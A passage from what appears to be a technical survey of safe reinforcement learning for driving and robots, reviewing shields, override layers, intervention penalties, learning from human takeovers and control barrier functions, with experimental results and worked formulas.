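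Könighofer and colleagues attribute the unpenalised learner's weakness to the shield blocking every dangerous move. The learner never lost 100 for such a move, so a dangerous move could look as good as a safe one. They suggest that the more surprising result, from the penalised learners, may occur because the penalty comes too early. An unshielded snake loses 100 when it crashes, but the shield penalises a move that could lead to a crash several steps later, and a learner may find it harder to connect that move with the danger. They did not test this explanation separately.

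Among snakes trained to be more cautious, with rewards that favoured apples over attacks, the one that learned without a shield again had the fewest collisions when all played without one. Adding penalties to the strict shield reduced collisions considerably, but adding them to the lenient shield did not.

### The ShieldNN driving experiments

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) compared planners with and without its safety filter in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to follow a curved road past stationary pedestrians placed at random. The planner, trained with PPO, received the distance and direction to the pedestrian and chose the throttle and steering. The filter could change only the steering and was designed to keep the car at least 4 m from the pedestrian.

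Ferlez and colleagues trained three planners for 6,000 episodes each: one without pedestrians or a filter, one with pedestrians but no filter, and one with both. They tested each planner in 200 episodes per condition, then repeated the tests after shifting the pedestrians' positions at random, typically by a metre or two. The table gives the share of episodes in which the car hit a pedestrian.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off | Filter off, pedestrians shifted |
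|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 0.5% | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 0% | 8.5% | 34% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 0% | 44% | 60% |

With the filter off, the planner trained with it hit pedestrians about five times as often as the planner trained without it. It completed only 62% of the route on average, compared with 95% for the other planner. Its reward included a term for staying away from obstacles, but this was evidently not enough to teach it to avoid them. The penalty for a collision was 100, but the filter allowed only three collisions during training, so the planner had almost no experience of that penalty.

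In the "filter on" column, the first planner scored nearly as well as the others, even though it had never met a pedestrian and hit one almost every time when it drove alone. Testing the planner and filter together can therefore hide how badly the planner drives by itself. Ferlez and colleagues conclude that the filter makes all three planners safe, which is correct for pedestrians but not for the road edge. By the end of training, the planner with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the planner without it. They attribute the difference to the filter, which steers away from the pedestrian without accounting for the road edge.

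### When reliance appears

The ShieldNN comparison used only one planner of each kind, and chance in training can matter a great deal. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 learners, with ten random seeds for each configuration, to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some learners became dependent on the override and others did not, even within the same configuration. Dependence was more common with PPO than with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience.

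In one set of PPO experiments, the layer switched to a backup controller whenever the proposed action would leave that controller unable to keep the system safe. Learners on the two-dimensional docking task succeeded in 92% of attempts with the layer and 34% without it. When each intervention carried a small penalty in training, they succeeded in 73% with the layer and 46% without it. In three dimensions, learners trained with the penalty did about as well without the layer (92%) as with it (89%).

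The pendulum learners succeeded every time in both conditions, probably because their reward was highest with the pendulum upright, far from the angle at which the layer acts. They had nothing to gain from approaching that angle.

Hamilton and colleagues also trained learners that recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one. These learners also did worse on the two-dimensional docking task once the layer was gone. This agrees with the earlier queue example, in which crediting executed actions did not by itself make the planner safe.

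A newer test separates the effect of the layer from that of a penalty. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles on a flat surface and evaluated it in 1,000 random layouts. A robot trained with a projection filter but no penalty for unsafe proposals reached the goal in 98.8% of layouts with the filter and 38.7% without it. A robot trained with neither reached the goal in 51.4%. When training combined the filter and the penalty, the success rate without the filter was 92.7%. The rate was 91.9% with the penalty alone, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in unassisted driving. They then used the combined method on a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

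Two driving studies found that planners trained with an override drove better without it than planners that had never had one. Both studies penalised the planner when the override intervened. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) taught a planner to follow another vehicle on a simulated motorway. Their layer set a minimum braking level based on the time gap to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision. For example, it required 20% of full braking at a gap of 1.6 s and full braking at 0.5 s. The car applied this level or the planner's own braking, whichever was stronger. Kuutti and colleagues tested every planner with the layer off, in ordinary and adversarial scenarios, and those trained with it drove more safely. A small network that could not learn the task by reinforcement learning alone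 learned to drive without collisions when it trained with the layer.

The other study used a one-tenth-scale racing car. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to steer the car under a supervisor that replaced unsafe choices with those of a simple path-following controller. Each intervention carried a penalty of 1 and ended the training episode, so the planner could not earn any reward after a rescue. In simulation on one track, the planner completed 95% of laps without the supervisor, compared with 70% for a planner that had learned by crashing. The second planner also had a different reward, based on progress and completed laps, so the supervisor may not account for the whole difference.

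The tests suggest that a penalty usually reduces reliance, but the snake game and the two-dimensional docking task show that some reliance can remain. EGPO and HACO, two driving methods in which an expert or a human takes over during training, provide further evidence about penalties.

Tests that remove the override after training remain rare, especially for driving. The three driving tests above used a simulator or a model car. Recent work often compares training with and without an override, which shows what the override adds but not how much the learner relies on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) includes an experiment without its safety component, but the training results change as well, which indicates that the component was missing from training too. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compare training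 with and without a shield and report no test in which a shielded learner loses its shield.

### Withdrawing the layer gradually

Engineers who want a planner to work without the override layer, or shield, can remove it before training ends. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this on six grid-world tasks, such as reaching an exit while avoiding robots that the learner can see only at close range. They warn that a learner whose shield disappears suddenly will be "overly reliant on the effect of the shield". They therefore apply the shield with a probability that falls gradually from 1 to 0, so that the learner occasionally experiences the result of an unsafe action while the shield still blocks most of them.

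Carr and colleagues trained learners for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. In the withdrawal experiments, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. The table shows the average number of episodes with a safety violation across the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
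| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

The shield allows no violations while it is fully active, so the 1,867 violations after a sudden switch-off all occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes, affecting nearly half of those episodes. Unlike learners in a strict removal test, these learners kept training after the switch-off, so the figure of 502 reflects what remained after a long period of correction.

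Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, there were fewer violations than after training without one, the opposite of the result in the snake game. This may be because rewards are rare in most of the grid worlds and an unshielded learner often fails before it finds one, so the shield gives it useful experience it would otherwise lack. In one maze, a learner moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one survived for about 47 steps on average and reached the goal.

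The queue example from the previous section helps explain why gradual withdrawal works. In that example, braking early became the better choice once the layer failed in more than about 1% of approaches. At that failure rate, the layer still prevents about 99% of the collisions, so the planner can learn to brake early while crashing only a few times.

Because the method requires those crashes to occur, it can only be used in simulators or where violations do little harm. Carr and colleagues propose it for shields that are more cautious than necessary and that engineers want to discard. A car developer could also turn the layer off during simulated training and back on in the finished vehicle.

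### Is reliance a defect?

If a car never drives without its override layer, poor results in a removal test may not matter, because passengers experience only the combined behavior of the planner and the layer. On this view, removing the layer for a test is like testing a car with its brakes disconnected.

Much recent research on safety filters favours using the same filter in training and deployment. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends including the filter in training so that the learner practises on the system engineers will evaluate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, says it is critical to keep the same filter in deployment, because the learner can then "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless overrides. The theorem by Oh and colleagues formally supports this view. It guarantees that a planner can match the best safe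 policy as long as the same perfect filter keeps running.

Training the planner to be safe without the override layer may also make it worse at its task. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the planner's reward so that safety does not compete with the task, and evaluates only the planner and filter together. The docking results only partly support this concern. With the layer on, the intervention penalty lowered success from 92% to 73% in two dimensions but raised it from 50% to 89% in three.

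The opposing argument is that two layers provide redundancy, which is how Kuutti and colleagues describe the rule-based layer, only if each can cover for the other. A planner that has left the braking to the rule-based layer cannot cover for that layer when it fails. In some machines, a safety layer may not be available. Yang and colleagues note that noisy position estimates make it difficult to run a filter on a real humanoid robot, which is one reason they want the robot to be safe without it.

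A calculation shows how much is at stake. Let *u* be the number of unsafe proposals per hour and *m* the probability that the override layer misses one. If every miss causes a collision, then

$$\text{collisions per hour}=u\times m$$

Suppose a planner makes one unsafe proposal every 1,000 hours and the layer misses one in 10,000 of these proposals. The car then has one collision every 10 million hours. Now suppose training with the layer makes unsafe proposals a hundred times as frequent, or one every ten hours. With the same layer, the car would have one collision every 100,000 hours. To restore the original rate, the layer could miss only one unsafe proposal in a million.

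The hundredfold increase is an illustration, and the measured increases are much smaller. In ShieldNN, with the filter off, the planner trained with it hit a pedestrian about five times as often as the planner trained without it. A hundredfold increase was impossible in that experiment because the planner trained without the filter already hit a pedestrian in 8.5% of episodes. A removal test also differs from a single missed intervention because the layer stays off for the whole drive, so one mistake can take the planner into situations it never met in training, where it makes more mistakes. If the layer misses once and then works again, it may still prevent a collision.

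The miss probability *m* may change with the planner. A planner that relies on the layer may make most of its extra unsafe proposals in routine situations, such as approaching a visible queue, which the layer handles especially well. If the layer misses only one in a million of these extra proposals, the total is about 0.2 collisions per million hours instead of 10. The outcome would be worse if the extra proposals came in situations the layer handles badly. A developer therefore cannot assume that a value of *m* measured with one planner holds for another.

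The multiplication also assumes that the layer can catch a mistake whatever its cause. This assumption fails when the planner and the layer rely on the same faulty perception. Suppose the car's sensors miss a stopped vehicle once in 100,000 hours, and each miss causes a collision. The planner keeps going, and the layer does not intervene because it has no record of the vehicle either. These misses add 10 collisions per million hours, whichever planner is used.

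| Planner | Collisions per million hours, no shared error | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| One unsafe proposal per 10 hours | 10 | 20 |

The better planner now only halves the collision rate, whereas before it reduced the rate a hundredfold. A developer in this position would gain more from giving the override layer separate sensing than from a planner that needs fewer corrections, because separate sensing could prevent up to 10 of the 10.1 remaining collisions.

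A planner that keeps its distance without relying on the safety filter can still protect against smaller perception errors. In ShieldNN, the planner and the filter both use the measured distance to the pedestrian, and a collision is possible once the centre of the car comes within 2.3 m. If that measurement were 2 m too long, the filter would hold the car at a measured 4 m when the real distance was 2 m, close enough for a collision. A planner that had learned to pass at a measured 7 m would really be 5 m away.

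## Charging the planner for interventions and takeovers

The removal tests suggest that a planner usually relies less on the override layer if each intervention reduces the planner's reward. In the queue example, where braking early earns a reward of 2 and keeping speed earns 3, a penalty of more than 1 per intervention makes braking early the better choice.

The result is different if the planner can also propose late hard braking. Late hard braking earns 3 without an intervention, so even a tiny penalty makes it better than keeping speed, but no penalty, however large, makes braking early better than both. The layer has nothing to correct, but the car still brakes late and hard. An intervention penalty gives the planner an incentive to brake on its own, but not always to brake earlier than the layer would.

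### A limit on takeovers

The right size for a penalty depends on all the other rewards, so it is hard to choose in advance. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead sets a limit on takeovers and adjusts the penalty during training to enforce it. The method, EGPO, trains a planner alongside an expert policy that can take over. The expert is a neural network trained at length beforehand, and it reached its destination in 86% of test episodes.

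At each step the planner proposes an action *a*, and a switch checks how likely the expert would be to choose *a* in the same state *s*. If this likelihood $\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)$ is at least a threshold η, the car executes the proposal. Otherwise the expert drives for that step:

$$(\hat a,\hat c)=\begin{cases}(a,\,0) & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a\mid s)\ge\eta\\ (a^{E},\,1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

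Here $\hat a$ is the executed action, $a^E$ is the expert's action and $\hat c$ records whether the expert took over. The planner learns with Soft Actor-Critic from its own steps and the expert's. For states where the expert drove, an extra term from Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the planner's proposals.

Peng and colleagues warn that a planner trained only in this way can profit from driving badly. If it keeps proposing dangerous actions, the expert keeps taking over and the planner collects the reward for the expert's driving. EGPO therefore maximises reward subject to a limit *C* on takeover steps per episode:

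$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c_t\Big]\le C$$

In the experiments, the limit *C* was 20, and an episode could last 1,500 steps. A *Lagrange multiplier* λ turns the limit into a penalty. The planner maximises its reward minus λ times the amount by which takeovers exceed the limit, and training raises λ while they exceed it.

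EGPO applies this penalty to individual proposals by training an *intervention critic*, a second value network that estimates how many takeover steps will follow an action. EGPO can therefore penalize a proposal that the switch would accept, because the proposal may lead to a situation where the expert has to take over a few seconds later.

The usual way of updating λ adds up past errors. The price then stays high for some time after takeovers have fallen below the limit, the planner overcorrects, and training swings back and forth. Peng and colleagues use a PID controller, a standard device in control engineering, which combines three terms:

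$$\lambda\leftarrow K_p\,\delta+K_i\int\delta\,di+K_d\,\frac{d\delta}{di}$$

The error δ is the average number of takeover steps per episode minus *C*, and *i* counts training iterations. The three gains are 5, 0.01 and 0.1. If *C* is 20 and the expert drives for an average of 30 steps per episode, δ is 10 and the first term is 50. This term falls to zero once the average reaches 20. The second term accounts for errors that persist, and the third lowers the penalty when takeovers are falling quickly.

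Peng and colleagues trained the planner for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, in 100 scenes of the MetaDrive simulator. They tested it without the expert in 50 other scenes. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations for the success rate. The safety cost rises by 1 with each failure, such as a collision.

| Version of EGPO | Test success rate | Safety cost per episode |
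|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Without the CQL term | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Without any driving reward | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Without PID control of λ | 0.67 ± 0.10 | 0.59 |
| With a rule-based switch | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Without intervention minimisation | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without intervention minimisation, the planner learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. This did no harm in training because the expert took over almost constantly, but the tests had no expert, and the car left the road every time.

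The version with a rule-based switch, in which the expert took over whenever another vehicle or the road edge came too close, is the closest to an ordinary override layer. Peng and colleagues attribute its lower success rate to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation. Experts with success rates of 60% and 30% produced worse planners, perhaps because their takeovers were erratic. Performance also fell as η rose above 0.05, because the stricter switch left the planner less room to explore.

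### A charge based on disagreement

A human can replace the expert network. Peng and colleagues tried this with one person on a single map, where the planner reached a success rate of 0.90 after 15,000 steps. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) then introduced HACO, a method designed for human supervisors. A person sits at a steering wheel, watches the simulated car and presses a paddle to take over.

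HACO uses no driving reward and instead learns a *proxy value* from the takeovers. Whenever the human is driving, training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action the planner proposed. Ordinary value updates, with the reward set to zero, then carry these values back to earlier states. The planner also gets a bonus for varying its actions, so that it explores what the human allows.

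The third part of the objective is a charge for takeovers. If $a_n$ is the planner's proposal and $a_h$ the human's action, the cost is

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two pairs, drawn as arrows. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, for example when the planner accelerates straight ahead and the human brakes.

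The length of the arrows does not affect the cost. If the planner proposes light braking and the human brakes as hard as possible, both with the wheel straight, the cost is 0. For a car approaching a queue, that difference in braking could determine whether it stops in time. The planner can still learn to brake harder from the proxy value, but not from this cost.

HACO applies the penalty only at the first step of a takeover, on the assumption that the planner's proposed action at that step provoked the takeover. A separate value network estimates the total penalty that will follow each action, and the planner's objective subtracts this estimate from the proxy value.

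Li and colleagues trained HACO for 30,000 steps in 50 MetaDrive scenes and tested it without a human in 50 others. Training took about 50 minutes, and the human drove for 8,316 steps on average. The researchers ran the full method three times, but each ablation only once because human time was limited. One person took part in each experiment.

| Version of HACO | Runs | Test success rate | Safety cost | Return |
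|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.79 | 349 |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 1 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 220 |
| Constant cost of 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 23 |
| Without intervention minimisation | 1 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 85 |

Without intervention minimisation, HACO's planner also drove straight at the road edge. That result comes from a single run, which is weak evidence, but EGPO failed in the same way with five seeds. Li and colleagues explain that the proxy value reflects how well the human and the planner drive together, so a position near the road edge can have a high value because the human is about to rescue the car.

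This failure occurred even though HACO's value updates credit the executed action. The human kept the planner from leaving the road, so nothing in its data showed the consequences or would have corrected a value estimate that was too high.

With a constant penalty, the planner did not move at all in the tests. The complete version does move, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it drives more conservatively than planners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Humans usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the planner learns to drive slowly and to give way often at junctions. A low takeover rate can therefore mean less progress. In a smaller test in the CARLA simulator, HACO's success rate in an unfamiliar town was only 0.35, the same as PPO's, though it needed 8,000 training steps compared with PPO's 500,000.

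### When the human reacts late

Li and colleagues attribute the planner's failure to move to the timing of takeovers. Suppose the planner accelerates towards a slower car, then starts to brake half a second later. A moment after that, the human takes over in response to the earlier acceleration. A constant takeover penalty then falls on the braking, which was the right action. If this happens often, the planner cannot learn which actions cause takeovers, and it may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty.

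The cosine cost reduces this error. The planner and the human are both braking when the takeover begins, so the cost is close to 0 and the planner receives almost no penalty for braking correctly. But the formula doesn't identify the earlier acceleration as the mistake, and it leaves almost no cost to pass back to that action.

EGPO's results support the timing explanation. EGPO also uses a constant cost of 1, yet it reached a success rate of 0.79 when Peng and colleagues removed the driving reward. Its expert network reacts within the same step, so each cost falls on the proposal that caused the takeover. However, EGPO also allows 20 takeover steps per episode and has a different expert, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

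EGPO and HACO also charge different steps. EGPO's switch judges a new proposal at every step, so it makes sense to charge the planner for every rejected one. HACO charges only the first step of a human takeover. The human may keep driving for several seconds after the danger has passed, and charges for those steps would depend more on the human's habits than on the planner's proposals. HACO's rule avoids this, but a takeover of 100 steps is then charged no more than one of five. When Li and colleagues had the human take over less often and for longer, the charges became sparse and the success rate fell to 0.40.

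### Charges from a rule-based layer

A rule-based layer checks each proposal before the car executes it, so the penalty cannot come late. The penalty can still be wrong if the rules are too strict.

Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner at Ford for a simulated three-lane motorway. The planner chooses one of 12 combinations of acceleration and lane change every second. The override layer requires the gap to the vehicle ahead to exceed 15 m plus the distance the car would close in three seconds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, for example, the gap must exceed 30 m. When a proposed action that keeps the car in its lane breaks this rule, the layer substitutes hard braking, ordinary braking or a steady speed, depending on the time to collision. It also blocks or aborts unsafe lane changes.

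For each rejected proposal, the algorithm stores two records. The first pairs the *proposed* action with the collision reward, although no collision occurred, and goes into a separate collision buffer. The second pairs the *executed* action with the reward that followed. Training draws on both buffers. The training target for a rejected action is the collision reward $r_{\text{col}}$, with no value added for later states, because a real collision would have ended the episode.

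The first record lets Q-learning assign a value to blocked actions, which it cannot do if it stores only executed ones. In the queue example, Nageshrao and colleagues' method would record −100 for keeping speed the first time the layer rejects that action, although no crash has occurred and no matter how reliable the layer is.

The drawback is that the planner learns to treat the layer's false alarms as collisions. In the earlier RSS example, it would treat holding speed at a 30 m gap as a crash, although a car with strong brakes could do so safely.

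In Nageshrao and colleagues' experiments, a planner trained without the layer never learned to drive acceptably and always ended in a collision. With the layer, training converged after about 2,000 episodes. They then let the planner keep learning from new rejections, to simulate updating cars after deployment. Over 30,000 episodes, the number of interventions fell but never reached zero. They suggest that the network's approximation errors and the rigid rules may be responsible. They report no test of the trained planner with the layer removed, so their results do not show how well it drives alone.

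Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, did run a removal test, with a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A control barrier function *h* measures how far the car is inside the safety envelope. For a car following another, *h* is the actual gap minus the safe gap. The layer requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -k\,h$$

with *k* normally set to 3 per second inside the envelope. If the car has 10 m to spare, *h* may shrink by up to 30 m/s. With 1 m to spare it may shrink by only 3 m/s, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. The layer projects the planner's proposal onto the nearest action that satisfies all such conditions, including those for lane boundaries and speed limits.

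Wang trained three planners with PPO: one without the layer, one with it, and one with the layer and the extra reward term

$$r_{\text{safe}}=-50\,\frac{|u_1-u_{1,\mathrm{RL}}|}{\dot\psi_{\max}}-50\,\frac{|u_2-u_{2,\mathrm{RL}}|}{a_{\max}}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the executed turning rate and acceleration, the versions marked RL are the planner's proposals, and the denominators are the largest permitted values. The penalty for a correction of a tenth of the maximum acceleration is 5, equal to the reward for getting one metre closer to the goal, and the penalty for a collision is 1,000.

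The tests used recorded traffic from German motorways and interactive traffic in the SUMO simulator. In the table, accidents are collisions and departures from the road.

| Training | Layer in test | Accidents, recorded traffic | Goal reached | Accidents, SUMO | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | Off | 3.8% | 83.4% | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| Layer | On | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Layer | Off | 48.1% | 47.7% | 38.7% | 35.3% |
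| Layer and penalty | On | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Layer and penalty | Off | 4.7% | 90.0% | 0.8% | 81.8% |

With the layer off, the unpenalised planner had an accident in almost half of the recorded scenarios, while the penalised planner was about as safe as the one that had never trained with a layer. The penalty lowered the share of goals reached from 93% to 88% in recorded traffic with the layer on, but raised it from 69% to 82% in SUMO. Wang tested only the best model from each training run, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between accident rates of 48% and 5%.

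An earlier motorway planner by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff uses a layer that masks unsafe options. Wang also reports that this planner had no collisions when the layer was active but collided in 23% of scenarios without it. Masking leaves no correction to measure, so to penalize such a planner, engineers have to count the options the layer removed, as in the snake game.

### Constant and proportional charges

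If the layer caps acceleration at 0.4 m/s² by projection, a constant charge of 1 treats proposals of 0.5 and 3 m/s² alike. When both are well outside the planner's usual range of variation, training gets no signal that a smaller proposal would be better. A charge proportional to the correction is 26 times as large for the second proposal as for the first. It restores a gradient that projection removes, pushing the planner back towards the envelope from any distance.

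A proportional charge is weak near the edge of the envelope. Under Wang's formula, the charge is only 0.5 per step for a proposal that exceeds the limit by 1% of the maximum acceleration. If the planner gains more than that by continuing to exceed the limit, it can keep triggering small corrections. A constant charge discourages small corrections as strongly as large ones. The choice therefore affects the intervention count after training, because a proportional charge may leave many tiny interventions and a constant one may leave fewer but larger ones. Engineers can combine the two, and they also use correction charges to reduce oscillation at the edge of the envelope.

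In a takeover, charging the planner in proportion to the difference between its action and the human's works only if the human's action is a reliable target. Wang's layer computes the nearest safe action, but a human driver may brake much harder than necessary, and a proportional charge would then teach the planner to do the same. HACO's cosine-based charge avoids this by ignoring how strongly the human responds, but it also fails to penalize the planner for braking too weakly.

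### Learning from the correction itself

More recent methods often train directly on human preferences instead of using a numerical penalty. A takeover shows that the human preferred one action to another in a particular state. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also applies this preference to states that the car has not yet reached.

Once a second, their system predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if the planner repeats its current action, and shows the path on a screen. The human takes over if the path leads to trouble. For each takeover step, the algorithm stores the human's action $a_h$ and the planner's rejected action $a_n$, then attaches this pair to the current state and the next few predicted ones. In each of these states $\tilde s$, training reduces the loss

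$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big)$$

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the policy π makes the human's action more likely relative to the rejected one. A second loss trains the planner to imitate the human's actions in the states where the human really drove.

The display addresses late takeovers by helping the human act before the danger is close. The planner then learns from the predicted states what to do if it gets closer to the danger than the human allowed. The method assumes that the human's present action would still be right a few steps later, which becomes less plausible the further ahead the prediction goes. In MetaDrive, predicting four steps ahead worked best.

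Five university students supervised the training. After 10,000 steps, of which the human drove 2,900, the planner had a success rate of 0.76 without supervision. HACO reached 0.11 after the same number of steps, although the human drove 6,300 of them. Li and colleagues reported 0.83 for HACO after 30,000 steps, so this comparison mainly shows that the newer method learns faster. With a neural network as the supervisor, the success rate was 0.81 for the complete method, 0.42 without the preference loss and 0.04 without the imitation loss. All the experiments were in simulators, and Cai and colleagues assume that the supervisor always demonstrates the best correction.

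*TakeAD* (2025) applies a similar sequence to a driving model that works from sensor data. The model first imitates an expert's driving after takeovers, and preference training then makes the expert's actions more likely than the model's own. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning from Mistakes* that methods of this kind learn only from what happens after the takeover. By then the car is already in danger, so the planner learns to recover but not to keep a larger safety margin.

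Their own method, TakeVLA, tunes a vision-language-action model. Such a model receives a camera image and a text instruction, writes a short statement of what it will do and why, and then outputs a path and a speed. A rule-based expert with full access to the simulator's data takes over for 2.5 seconds in three cases:

- the expert would slow down behind another vehicle, but the model has not responded for half a second;
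- a collision will occur within one second at the present speeds;
- the car is stuck in dense traffic because it missed a chance to change lane.

After a takeover, the model learns to reproduce the expert's driving and an explanation of it. The second before the takeover has no expert driving to copy, so Gao and colleagues train only the model's text output on those frames. They label the frames with a warning suited to the coming problem, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Because the model bases its path and speed on its text, an earlier warning should lead to earlier braking.

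The last stage, Scenario Dreaming, uses reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the takeover scenes. The model generates eight candidate outputs for each scene. The reward penalises collisions and distance from the expert's path, but not the takeover itself. Training favours the outputs that score above the group's average.

Gao and colleagues tested TakeVLA without the expert on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA. After three rounds of collecting takeovers and training, the share of routes completed in time and without a violation rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. The average time to collision with vehicles and people ahead rose about 12% from 7.23 seconds.

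An ablation of the first round separates the effects of takeovers and warnings. Training on the takeovers alone raised the success rate from 64.8% to 68.5% and the time to collision to 7.56 seconds. Adding the warnings before takeovers increased the time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds but hardly changed the success rate. This fits the paper's argument that data from before the takeover mainly affects the safety margin.

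In that experiment, a program decided when to take over. Real drivers are less consistent. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities, some drivers took over too late and others took over when the car's plan was reasonable. A planner that directly imitates these recordings can learn to react late or to avoid manoeuvres that were fine.

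Ren and colleagues therefore create alternatives to each recorded path. Some start the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others are variations on the planner's proposals. A separate network, trained on expert driving and the takeover logs, scores them. The best alternative replaces the recorded path as the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores clearly higher. In a sample of the training data, this replaced about 34% of the targets in that period.

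The test used 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, with the surrounding traffic following its recorded paths. The original planner succeeded in 70.9% of them, a planner that imitated the recordings in 75.3%, and the one with revised targets in 81.6%. When other vehicles cut in, plain imitation lowered the success rate from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the revised targets raised it to 92.7%.

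In a separate comparison, the success rate rose with the size of the allowed time shift. It was 75.3% when the correction could start only half a second earlier, 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Having more alternatives to choose from may explain part of the gain, but the pattern suggests that some drivers' corrections came about two seconds too late to serve as good examples.

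## Safety layers trained together with the planner

An intervention penalty gives training one number for each correction. When the override layer is part of the planner's network, training can also calculate how the executed action would change if the proposal changed slightly. Most of these differentiable safety layers solve a small optimisation problem at every time step. Several use a control barrier function as the constraint. Wang's motorway planner does too, but its safety layer is outside the network.

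### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* measures how far the car is inside the safety envelope, with *h* zero at the edge and negative outside. The layer allows only actions that keep $dh/dt\ge -k\,h$ for a positive constant *k*. If this condition holds at every instant, *h* at time *t* is at least $h(0)\,e^{-kt}$, so a car that starts inside the envelope never crosses the edge. A function *h* qualifies as a control barrier function only if the car has at least one possible action that satisfies the condition in every state inside the envelope.

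Suppose a car approaches a queue of stopped traffic at speed *v* and distance *d*, and engineers assume that it can brake at 4 m/s². A natural choice for *h* is the distance that would remain after the car had braked to a stop:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{8}$$

If the car accelerates at *a*, then *d* falls at the rate *v* and *v* rises at the rate *a*. The condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

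$$a\le 4\Big(\frac{k\,h}{v}-1\Big)$$

At 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 m to stop. The table shows the limit in m/s² at four distances.

| Distance to queue | *h* | Limit, *k* = 0.5 | Limit, *k* = 1 | Limit, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 m | 20 m | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The constant *k* determines how early the layer acts. If the planner proposes to hold its speed, the layer starts to brake at 32.5 m with *k* at 0.5, but only at 17.5 m with *k* at 2. At the edge, all three values of *k* require the same braking. The limit never falls below −4 m/s² inside the envelope, so the car always has an allowed action.

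### How BarrierNet works

Safety layers of this kind grew out of OptNet, a 2017 method by Amos and Kolter for placing a small optimisation problem inside a neural network. Markgraf and colleagues name two early uses in reinforcement learning, both from 2018, one by Dalal and colleagues and the other, OptLayer, by Pham and colleagues. OptLayer updated the policy twice, first for the unsafe proposed action with a penalty, then for the corrected action. In 2020, Pereira and colleagues combined OptNet with control barrier functions but kept the barrier functions fixed during training.

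Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, let training adjust the constant *k* as well. One of their examples is a simulated motorway merge in which each car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. The barrier function is the gap minus 1.8 times the car's own speed. An ordinary network receives the positions and speeds of both cars and outputs two numbers, a proposed acceleration *f* and a positive coefficient *p* that replaces *k*. The final layer then solves

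$$\min_u\;(u-f)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1.8\,u\le v_{\text{lead}}-v+p\,h$$

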